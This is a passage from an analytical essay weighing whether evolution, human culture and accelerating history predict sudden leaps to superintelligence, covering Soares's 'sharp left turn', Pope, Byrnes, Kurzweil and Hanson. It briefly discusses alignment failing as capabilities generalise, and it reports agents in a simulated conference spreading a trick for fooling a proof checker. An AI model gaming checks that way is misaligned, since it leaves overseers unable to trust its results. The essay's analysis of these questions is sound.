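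If AI made a jump like the one between apes and humans, many unrelated abilities should improve sharply at once. The closest example so far is training models to reason at length, which improved mathematics, programming and science at about the same time. This may have helped to steepen Epoch's trend line, but it did not produce a sudden jump in it. That is moderate evidence against the view that AI below human level advances through rare, general leaps.

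The record is much weaker evidence about AI above human level. Epoch's index combines tests that people wrote and can mark, and the best systems are approaching top scores on the hard ones. Its points also have no fixed relation to effects in the world, so a 15-point gain could mean a somewhat better assistant or a machine that replaces a research department. Human researchers also directed most of the progress in the record. If AI took over that work and the feedback became self-sustaining, the old growth rate would no longer be a reliable guide. ARC-AGI-3 is no better a guide, because people can solve all of it, so a rapid rise towards full marks shows only rapid progress towards human performance.

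The chimpanzee comparison has the same limitation. It is evidence of a large gain between apes and humans, but a jump beyond human intelligence would require another threshold. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that there isn't one, an idea he takes from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at the human level can in principle think anything thinkable. He replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so human minds are evidently not universal in any useful sense. He adds that machines could do things humans can't, such as rewrite their own code, run on more hardware and carry out billions of sequential steps without error. Computers have been able to do the last of these for decades, which made them excellent at calculation but not generally intelligent. Whether rewriting their own code would have a larger effect depends on how good they are at research,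 which we can't infer from hominid skulls.

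## Does human culture show that AI will suddenly outrun its training?

Most of the difference between a Stone Age band and a space agency is knowledge that people learned rather than inherited genetically. Natural selection built the brain slowly, and human learning then changed the world much faster than genes could. AI training might likewise slowly produce a system that can learn for itself, and that system's own learning might then take its abilities far beyond what training gave it.

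Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such an event a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The hypothesis is that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise across many domains while its alignment, its fit with what its developers want, fails to keep up. Soares guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He cites the Moon landing as a precedent, since evolution did not select humans for rocket engineering, yet their brains turned out to be good enough for it. Human evolution is also the precedent for the claim about alignment, since selection favoured reproduction but people invented condoms.

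Soares's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Apart from the comparison with apes, he argues that many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, just as sharing out apples and adding up coins both teach arithmetic. Training on enough tasks should eventually produce those habits, which would also work on tasks the system had never seen. Training language models to reason at length has produced broad gains, which gives this argument some support, but there was no sudden jump in overall capability.

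Soares mentions the objection that humans overtook other animals simply by inventing culture, and that nothing that starts out inside an existing culture could do the same. He chooses not to argue the point. The objection matters because if culture caused the human leap, that leap is weak evidence about what a single powerful learner can do.

### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture can produce technologies that nobody could have created alone, because each generation builds on what the last one learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people had shown them that a fern called nardoo was edible, but the explorers did not learn the full method of preparing it, which removes most of its toxin. They wasted away while eating large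 amounts of it.

The people who developed that method need not have known why it worked. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) cites experiments in which successive groups of participants improved a technique without understanding the improvement, just by copying the solutions that succeeded. Humans seem disposed to copy others from an early age. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* (2022) describes studies in which infants watched someone tap a box before opening it, then copied the tap although it did not help open the box.

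Researchers have compared children with apes to find out what makes cumulative culture possible. For *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees had very similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better than either ape at imitating, communicating by gesture and reading intentions. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children would have been ahead on every kind of test. The result suggests that social learning develops early in humans, but it is weaker evidence about adults, because children of that age still have most of their mental development ahead of them.

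Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), tested whether groups could build on one solution to reach the next. They used a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best reward.

| Group | Time with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
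|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| 35 children aged 3 and 4 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |

The children told each other which buttons to push, copied one another and gave away rewards 215 times. No chimpanzee or monkey voluntarily gave food to another. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires a package of teaching, imitation and generosity. However, *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (2018) notes that their study never tested whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports that test, and children did reach the last stage without social support. The species clearly differ, but the children may not have accumulated anything that one child couldn't have worked out alone.

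Adults do improve on each other's work in the laboratory, sometimes just by examining it. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked chains of people to use everyday materials to build baskets for carrying rice. The baskets improved about as much when builders could only examine earlier ones as when they could watch others or be taught, although teaching made the baskets more robust. In other experiments, improvement was more likely with teaching or language, and in larger groups.

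Chimpanzees are also reluctant to abandon a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* (2016), researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box and then let them watch a quicker one. Only a small minority switched until the researchers made the old method considerably worse. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (2022), Davis, Rawlings and colleagues found that most of the children they studied switched after seeing a better method. An animal that rarely switches to better methods will accumulate few improvements, even if it copies well.

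### Pope's arithmetic

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), accepts that humans took a sharp left turn but attributes it to a peculiarity of evolution. He calls evolution an outer optimiser, a process that shapes learners, and the learning inside each brain an inner optimiser. Most animals lose what they have learned when they die, because they pass on only their genes, which selection changes slightly each generation. Humans got around this limit by teaching their children some of what they knew.

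Pope estimates how much difference that made. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each person then makes

2 × 630 million = about 1.26 billion updates per generation,

while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, culture still advances by about 126,000 updates for each step of evolution, which Pope rounds to 100,000. The leap needed no sudden improvement in the brain, because brains had been doing this much learning all along and nearly all of it had gone to waste.

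The calculation treats one brain update as worth at least one generation of selection, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody has measured the value of either. Early culture also can't have moved 100,000 times faster than genes. At that pace, one generation of culture would match two million years of evolution, yet hominids made much the same hand axe for over a million years. Most of what a child learns, such as its parents' language, is knowledge the group already has, so most brain updates maintain a culture and only a few add to it. Pope's argument still holds if the unused capacity was enormous, but capacity alone can't explain why culture took so long to speed up.

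### Do developers waste as much as evolution did?

Pope infers that AI won't repeat the human leap because its developers have left no comparable source of progress unused. Each animal went through billions of steps of learning, and the results were lost when it died, before evolution took a single step. An AI company that copied this would train millions of tiny models, discard them all and slightly adjust the training method. AI companies actually put most of their computing into one large model. OpenAI prepared for GPT-4, for example, by testing its methods on models that used a thousandth of the computing or less. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing as the final run.

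He also cites research on learning to learn, in which an outer process trains a system to learn new tasks quickly. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer process. A later study found about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning.

Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which sounds like the loss of learning at death. But the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. If each year's model uses four times as much as the last, all its predecessors together used

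1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much as the newest. Reusing their training perfectly would therefore add only a third to the new model's. Even allowing for large errors in Pope's figure of 100,000, AI has nothing similar to gain from this source.

The inference is weaker for what models work out after training. A model may find a solution for one user, but it normally does not retain it after the conversation ends. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion words and then writes a trillion words a day for its users. In 15 days it writes as much as it read in training, and in a year about 24 times as much. Much of this is repetitive or wrong, and developers already select some of it for training. The loss is still far smaller than evolution's, but large enough that a good way to keep the useful part could matter.

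Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares training with learning over a human lifetime instead, because training is a kind of learning, while evolution changes the instructions for building a learner.

| Human history | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Researchers' search for better designs |
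| Genome | The trained network | The code used to train a network |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning while in use | Training |
| Millennia of culture | Discoveries that AIs build on | Discoveries that AIs build on |

The last row is the same either way. Comparing training with a human lifetime removes the reason to expect a sudden leap during training, but it doesn't tell us what will happen when trained systems start to build on their own discoveries.

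Byrnes thinks Pope explains only part of how human culture builds knowledge. He argues that culture needs a supply of ideas that people can pass on, a way of selecting the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which each success becomes the basis for the next attempt. Pope concentrates on passing ideas on, which language models already do well. Byrnes's example of the whole process is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

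AlphaZero improved without new data too, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. Programs that check proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Economics, law and military strategy have no such automatic check, so people have to judge whether an idea makes sense, and they can get better at judging. Byrnes argued in early 2025 that the AI models then available did not combine selection with accumulation to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can stop believing it permanently, and the next edition of the textbook can leave it out. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but the correction did not last. Byrnes expects that some future method will supply the missing parts, and that the transition will probably happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

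### Does a known cause cancel the precedent?

Pope concludes from his explanation that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, evolution is no evidence at all about how suddenly AI will advance. He compares evolution to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but this is no evidence about whether other carmakers' cars will.

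Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would discard most historical comparisons, because we usually know something about the mechanism behind a precedent and it rarely applies exactly to the new case. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have treated that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. If a gradual history would have been evidence against a sudden leap, the actual, sudden history must be some evidence for one.

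The test is valid, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that learners have a general tendency to leap ahead of the process that built them. If they do, the human leap was certain. If they don't, it was still 95 per cent likely if Pope is right about culture, but only 1 per cent likely if he is wrong. On learning of the human leap, someone who is sure that Pope is right should raise the probability of a general tendency from 50 to 51 per cent, while someone who gives his explanation an even chance should raise it to 68 per cent. So "no evidence" is nearly correct only for someone who is confident that Pope is right.

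Many other animals also learn from each other, which is a reason for less confidence. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a machine that released food. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill after watching a successful animal at least nine times. Many others watched often but never learned. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees could learn from trained bees how to open a two-step puzzle box.

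Some researchers go further and claim that animals have cumulative culture. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists such claims for New Caledonian crows, baboons, pigeons, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose. Wild chimpanzees in different places have their own elaborate ways of cracking nuts, collecting honey and fishing for termites, which might be local additions to older, simpler methods. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* acknowledges that researchers infer this history rather than observe it. Dean and colleagues found no animal tradition that had unambiguously grown more complex over time.

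Even simple copying among apes raises a problem for Pope's explanation. If apes could already pass on some of what they learned, and passing on more would have been hugely valuable, natural selection had millions of years to improve their ability to do so. Perhaps the benefits of copying more did not outweigh the drawbacks until something else changed, such as the arrival of language, fire, cooperation in larger groups, or a first stock of knowledge worth copying. In that case, the human leap required that other change as well as a way to preserve knowledge after individuals died.

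We can't identify which ingredient started cumulative culture by studying the skills of living people. Once survival had depended on culture for thousands of generations, selection would have favoured good learners and teachers, whatever had started the process. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses this problem for teaching, which may have caused cumulative culture or developed because of it.

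This uncertainty weakens both sides, because neither Pope nor Soares can show whether AI lacks an ingredient whose arrival would cause a leap. Pope's point about waste is still sound as far as it goes, because it depends on how developers train AI rather than on what happened to hominids.

### Pope's own routes to a fast takeoff

Pope thinks AI might still take off quickly in two ways. AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, or it could seek out training data that gives it useful new abilities. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI might run rapid experiments and learn from each result, much faster than human scientists. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster. He also expects the gains to be less general. In his view, humans became good at so many things because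 science kept giving them new things to learn from, not because of some small change to the brain.

Mowshowitz replies that both routes closely resemble culture. AI that improves AI is like people working out how to teach other people, and AI that collects its own data is like parents preparing lessons for their children. He adds that an AI able to do research at a human level, but faster and in many copies, might speed up development by orders of magnitude after all. Even if automation came in stages, a takeoff lasting a few years would be very sharp by historical standards. Pope and Mowshowitz disagree partly over what counts as sharp, since a takeoff of a few years could be far too fast for governments to handle and still be gradual compared with a 100,000-fold change.

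Byrnes thinks Pope treats new measurements as the main limit on discovery, when the quality of the thinking matters at least as much. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of experimental work, and the data for a discovery may already exist in published papers that nobody has analysed well. An AI with excellent judgement could therefore advance quickly with few new experiments. When the answer depends on a slow experiment, such as growing a cell culture, good judgement can reduce the number of trials but can't speed up each one.

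### What has changed since 2023?

When Pope wrote, a model inherited little from its predecessors except the text they had added to the internet and the methods their developers had learned. Developers now routinely train models on other models' outputs. Pope had already compared culture to this kind of training, in which one network teaches another. For example, a strong model can work through a million problems, a checker can keep the correct solutions, and a new model can learn from them. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models are already improving their successors' training data in this way.

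AI has therefore acquired a form of inheritance without a sudden jump in broad capability, which supports Pope's argument. Developers gradually increased how much was passed from one model to the next, and each new model already had most of what it could gain from its predecessor. The first humans to teach their children had much more knowledge that had not yet been passed on.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks weakens his case. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every word, but in reinforcement learning it may work for hours before it receives a score. Suppose each attempt produces 100,000 words of reasoning and commands, and developers adjust the model after every 1,000 attempts. If the only feedback is pass or fail, the model learns from just 1,000 marks for every 100 million words of work. This is closer to evolution, which also gets little information from each long life. The comparison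 is only partial, since a model keeps its existing abilities between attempts, while an animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned. But current training does discard a good deal of information, so a better way of learning from each attempt might bring a large gain.

Persistent memory addresses this loss. Agents can now keep notes from one session to the next, though they lose whatever they don't write down. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning as well as its notes, which suggests how much memory can matter. However, that memory lasted for one game, not from one generation of models to the next, and the software differed in other ways too. Still, better memory could make progress more abrupt than the growth of training runs would suggest.

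AI systems could eventually share more than written notes. People have to compress what they learn into speech or writing, which others then have to reconstruct, but developers can copy a whole AI system, including its memories. A model made of a trillion two-byte numbers takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying ten gigabytes a second could copy in under four minutes. Identical models can also pool the changes they make during training, so that each learns from the experience of all. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that cultural evolution among superintelligent AIs would eventually be much faster than it is among people.

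Their claim concerns systems that don't yet exist, and they mention that current ones may be unable to learn how to make decisions just by watching a record of someone else's. A video of an expert driver, for instance, doesn't show what the driver noticed before braking. Models with different designs also can't combine their adjustments directly, so they have to use text or examples instead.

Faster sharing helps most when sharing is the slow part. If a research group takes ten months to make a discovery and two months to teach it to everyone else, instant teaching shortens the cycle from twelve months to ten. Faster sharing also spreads mistakes, such as the trick for fooling the proof checker at the simulated conference that Genewein and colleagues describe. The agents there passed ideas on very well but selected poorly among them, the combination Byrnes warned about.

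Selection has improved most where a computer can check the answer. In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. Genewein and colleagues now list hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of which a proof checker can verify. They also list a proposed machine-checked proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Tests can catch many of the errors in such a conversion, so later work can build safely on earlier work.

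There is much less evidence that agents accumulate knowledge when their answers can't be checked automatically. Kirgis and colleagues set agents to work on unpublished research questions, and the agents soon gave up their most ambitious aims, whereas Byrnes's mathematicians would have kept going. If a group of agents kept going for a month on a subject without a proof checker, and ended with better ideas than they had after the first week, that would be a much stronger sign of a coming left turn than any comparison with early humans.

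## Does the quickening pace of evolution and history point to superintelligence?

Genes change slowly, human culture changes much faster, and AI could change faster still. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats all three as one process that has been speeding up since life began, and he expects superintelligence to be its next product. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next. DNA gave early life a way to record designs that worked. Much later, one species combined reasoning with an opposable thumb and began to make tools. People use tools to make better tools, so Kurzweil regards technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution.

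No method can improve forever, but Kurzweil argues that a new one takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but integrated circuits were already the fifth way of building computers, after mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the process.

Kurzweil estimated that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. He concluded that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure follows if each decade counts at the pace it ends with:

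10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

It is hard to test, because nobody has defined what a year of progress contains.

### A countdown from the origin of life

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By "singularity" he means a period, beginning around 2045, when technology will change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The chart runs from the origin of life through the first complex cells, mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens* to farming, writing, printing, the computer and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points lie close to a straight line.

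Life began roughly four billion years ago, and Kurzweil puts the first complex cells two billion years later. He puts the World Wide Web 14 years after the personal computer, which appeared about 30 years before the book. Each gap is therefore about half the age of the earlier event. If every gap were exactly half, the line would be perfectly straight.

A list of events can produce such a line even if history never sped up. Suppose one important event has happened every year for a million years. A historian remembers recent events better than remote ones, so the chance that an event older than ten years makes the list is 10 divided by its age in years.

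| Age of event | Events that really happened | Chance of inclusion | Typical gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 100 years | 1 a year | 1 in 10 | 10 years |

The typical gap is always a tenth of the event's age, so the points scatter around a straight line. History seems to have sped up 10,000-fold, although its pace never changed. A historian who picked equal numbers of events from each tenfold stretch of time would get a similar line even if important events had been getting rarer.

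The axes also limit where the points can go. Every event on the list happened before the present, so the gap between one event and the next cannot be longer than the age of the earlier event. Half of the chart is therefore empty whatever events are on the list.

Technological change has probably sped up since the Stone Age, but the straight line is poor evidence of that acceleration, because a biased list would produce the same line.

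Another problem is that Kurzweil's biological milestones include a series of nested groups: mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group belongs to the one before, so it had to appear later. A biologist could make a similar list for a beetle, from animals through arthropods and insects to the beetle's own genus and species, and its last few entries would probably cluster near the present too.

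The gaps also depend on how events are grouped. Kurzweil combines complex cells and multicellular organisms into one point, though they are hundreds of millions of years apart on other lists, but gives *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens* a point each. He also combines some recent inventions, such as the telephone and radio, so not all his choices exaggerate the acceleration.

### Drum, Kelly and Modis

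Kurzweil denied that the line depends on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Combining lists reduces the effect of one person's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the lists share.

The lists were not fully independent either. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected much of the data, complained that one of the fifteen was his own average of thirteen others. He added that most of the lists covered only part of history, because each specialist had concentrated on one field. This gave the milestones uneven weights.

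In 2005, the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years earlier. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, explained that a chart of this kind points to whatever date it counts back from, so one drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. This happens because, if each event is half as old as the one before, infinitely many events fit in before that date.

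Kurzweil answered both critics, replying to Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He called Drum's extension invalid because a logarithmic axis of past time can't extend into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated. To make a forecast, he would plot progress against calendar years and check that nothing was about to stop the trend. He is right about the axis, but this means "Countdown to Singularity" gives no date for a singularity. His reply also leaves the problem of selection unresolved, and that problem affects claims about the past as much as claims about the future.

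Modis objected to extrapolation for a different reason. He thinks growth under competition eventually meets a limit and follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially before levelling off. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles every decade and can never exceed 1,000. After 50 years it has reached 31, compared with 32 for unlimited doubling, so early data can't show where the ceiling is. After 100 years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after 150 years they are 970 and 32,768.

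Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Kurzweil thought he and Modis disagreed only about when the curves would level off. An S-curve is no more reliable than an exponential if the forecaster has to guess its ceiling. Fisher and Severini describe how Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

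Kurzweil based his forecasts for AI mostly on the falling price of computing, which he extrapolated and compared with estimates of how much computing the brain does. In 2005 he predicted that software models of human intelligence would be effective by the mid-2020s, and that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by the end of the 2020s. That timing looks good now, although he expected developers to copy the brain region by region, and they did not. His success is evidence for extrapolating measurable quantities, such as the price of computing, but not for extrapolating from the milestone chart.

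### Hanson's growth modes

World economic output can also be measured, at least roughly, without deciding which inventions matter. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits curves to estimates of output over two million years and describes three modes of growth, based on foraging, farming and industry. Within a mode, output doubles at a steady rate. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

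World output now doubles in a little over 20 years. If we round this to 20 years and assume that each mode of growth is exactly 100 times faster than the one before, farming economies would have doubled every 2,000 years and foraging economies every 200,000. The next mode would double every 73 days, or grow 32-fold in a year. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within a century.

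The date comes from counting doublings. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post about economic history, lists how long each doubling took, starting from the year 0.

| Doubling ended | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Output doubled six times between 1765 and 1995 and has doubled about once since, so it has grown roughly 128-fold in the industrial era. One or two more doublings would bring the total to "a few hundred", the point at which the earlier modes gave way. At the present rate, that would happen between about 2040 and the 2060s.

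The forecast rests on only two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as those two, it would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between them. The number of growth modes is also uncertain, since Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the data well too.

The table doesn't clearly support a farming mode with a steady growth rate. Doubling times fell from 1,000 years to 200 before industry had much effect, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a step. But the early figures are too rough to settle this. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a mathematical model of this history admitted that the data might be too poor for such a model to improve on verbal debate. Hanson's paper and the blog post also don't independently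 confirm each other, because an earlier version of the paper and the post both draw on estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong.

The pattern also can't continue for long. With a doubling time of 73 days, output would grow 256-fold in about 19 months. If another mode then began with growth a hundred times faster, output would double every 18 hours. Some physical limit would break the pattern, possibly before even one more mode began.

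Hanson's results suggest that a new growth mode arrives more smoothly when it complements the old one than when it replaces it. Farming largely substituted for foraging, while industry complemented farming, so the industrial revolution was a smoother change. The arrival of AI might also be smoother if AI still needs existing mines, factories and power stations, but it could be more sudden if AI can replace them quickly. The growth figures don't show which is more likely, or whether a faster mode would require superintelligence, since large numbers of systems at about human level might be enough.

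Recent data give less reason to expect acceleration. In the table, doubling times stopped getting shorter after 1975. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year reaches 200 after 50 years, while growth of 2 per cent a year would take it to 269. Additive growth therefore slows in percentage terms. This is evidence against the idea that technology naturally grows exponentially, but only for economies in which people did nearly all the research.

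### Does evolution favour intelligence?

Kurzweil's law also assumes that biological evolution moves towards greater order and intelligence. The most complex living things today are more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. In his 1996 book *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could happen without any tendency towards complexity. Life began close to its simplest possible form, so it had room to become much more complex but not much simpler.

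A simple model shows the effect. At each step, a lineage becomes one unit more complex or one unit simpler, with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only become more complex. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum, and about one in 300 is at least 30 units above it.

In a driven trend, by contrast, selection pushes lineages towards greater complexity wherever they start. The simplest forms should tend to disappear, and lineages far from the minimum should gain complexity more often than they lose it. But bacteria still flourish, and many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had. This fits Gould's account better, at least for life as a whole. Selection can still drive a trend within one branch. The tripling of hominid brain size, for example, is hard to explain as random drift.

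Spread from a minimum also slows with time. In the model, the average lineage takes 10,000 steps to get 80 units above the minimum, a hundred times as long as it takes to get a tenth as high. If Gould is right about most of the history of life, Kurzweil can't assume that evolution as a whole has a built-in tendency to accelerate. He would need a specific cause, such as human culture, which has existed for only a tiny part of the time his chart covers.

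Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence helps a species persist. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million with little change in form. Some sulphur bacteria look almost the same as they did 2.3 billion years ago. Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. When an asteroid ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to burrow or live in water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into the niches the dinosaurs had left.

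Large brains can help individual animals survive and still put their species at risk. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains had lower death rates, and another in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He adds that humans have created new ways to destroy themselves, from nuclear weapons to engineered diseases.

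Klotz's comparison is partly unfair, because it compares one young species, humans, with whole groups. Horseshoe crabs include several genera, and no single species has lasted 450 million years. Primates, the equivalent group for humans, have lasted at least 65 million years. Klotz concedes that 300,000 years is too short to judge general intelligence, and that no animal in an earlier mass extinction was clever enough to foresee or prevent it.

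Klotz's evidence still counts against treating intelligence as evolution's goal, but it has much less bearing on whether AI will become superintelligent. AI companies gain from models that can prove theorems, an ability that would be of no use to a horseshoe crab. If intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, that could cut AI development short, but we can't establish such a tendency from a single species that has so far survived.

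### Bursts and pauses in AI

Researchers disagree about evolution's pace as well as its direction. In 1972 Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species usually change little for long periods and that most change happens in brief bursts when new species form. The theory doesn't imply that the bursts become more frequent, so it doesn't support a law of acceleration.

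Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the pattern to AI and claim that the pace is accelerating. They divide the field's history into five eras, beginning in 1943, 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017. The first four lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the current one has already lasted 9. They also divide the current era into shorter epochs and expect the next epoch, a period of autonomous discovery and self-directed improvement, to begin between about 2026 and 2030.

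Their dates don't support the acceleration they describe. They state that the interval between GPT-3 in 2020 and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 was less than half the interval between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But GPT-3 appeared in June 2020 and o1 in September 2024, a little over four years apart, compared with about five years between the earlier breakthroughs. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT, which they count as a turning point too.

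Baciak and colleagues treat the faster rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index after April 2024 as independent evidence for punctuated equilibrium. But punctuated equilibrium means a burst after a period of stability, and the index went from one steady rate of growth to another. They offer a mathematical test for a burst, based on how quickly the mix of AI systems in use changes, but leave its threshold to be measured later. Without a threshold, the arrival of almost any popular new model could count as a burst.

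They acknowledge that the comparison with biology is imperfect, because biological evolution is undirected while technology involves deliberate design, investment and strategy. They also admit that they chose their eras in retrospect and that the boundaries are matters of judgement. Because developers can aim at an ability and pay for it, a fast advance in AI is more plausible than evolution's record would suggest. But the record is also a poor guide to timing, since people can change their aims or stop paying.

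### From a trend to a certainty

Kurzweil calls the singularity our destiny, which is a stronger claim than that acceleration will probably continue. Fisher and Severini trace this kind of claim back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams inferred a "law of acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal production, and later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal production did not grow without limit, and progress did not become infinite by 2025. Adams was right that technology would transform the world during the century, but he had no good reason to expect the trend he measured to continue.

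Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects AI to transform society has to accept that machines are capable of genuine intelligence that people can recognise, that the forces that shaped past progress will continue to operate, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. People who think a transformation is likely need only find these propositions plausible, but anyone who calls it inevitable has to be certain of all three. Someone who gave each proposition a probability of 90 per cent, and treated them as independent, would have to put the probability of all three being true at only 73 per cent.

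A past trend is especially weak support for the claim about exponential growth, because good ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argued. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year just to produce new ideas at a constant rate, and extrapolating from past progress can't show whether effort will grow that fast.

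They regard all three propositions as beyond scientific proof, but this goes too far. They use "AGI" loosely to mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Tests of current systems are direct evidence about whether machines can do that, and economists can measure whether research is speeding up. Such evidence can't make a forecast certain, but it can make one forecast much more reasonable than another.

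Fisher and Severini also point out that believing superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligence would drive rivals to compete to build it first. If enough companies and governments believe that someone will succeed, each has a reason to invest before the others do, and their investment makes success more likely. A trend that depends on those decisions is less reliable than a law of nature, because governments and investors can change their minds.

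## Will natural selection among AI systems drive them toward superintelligence?

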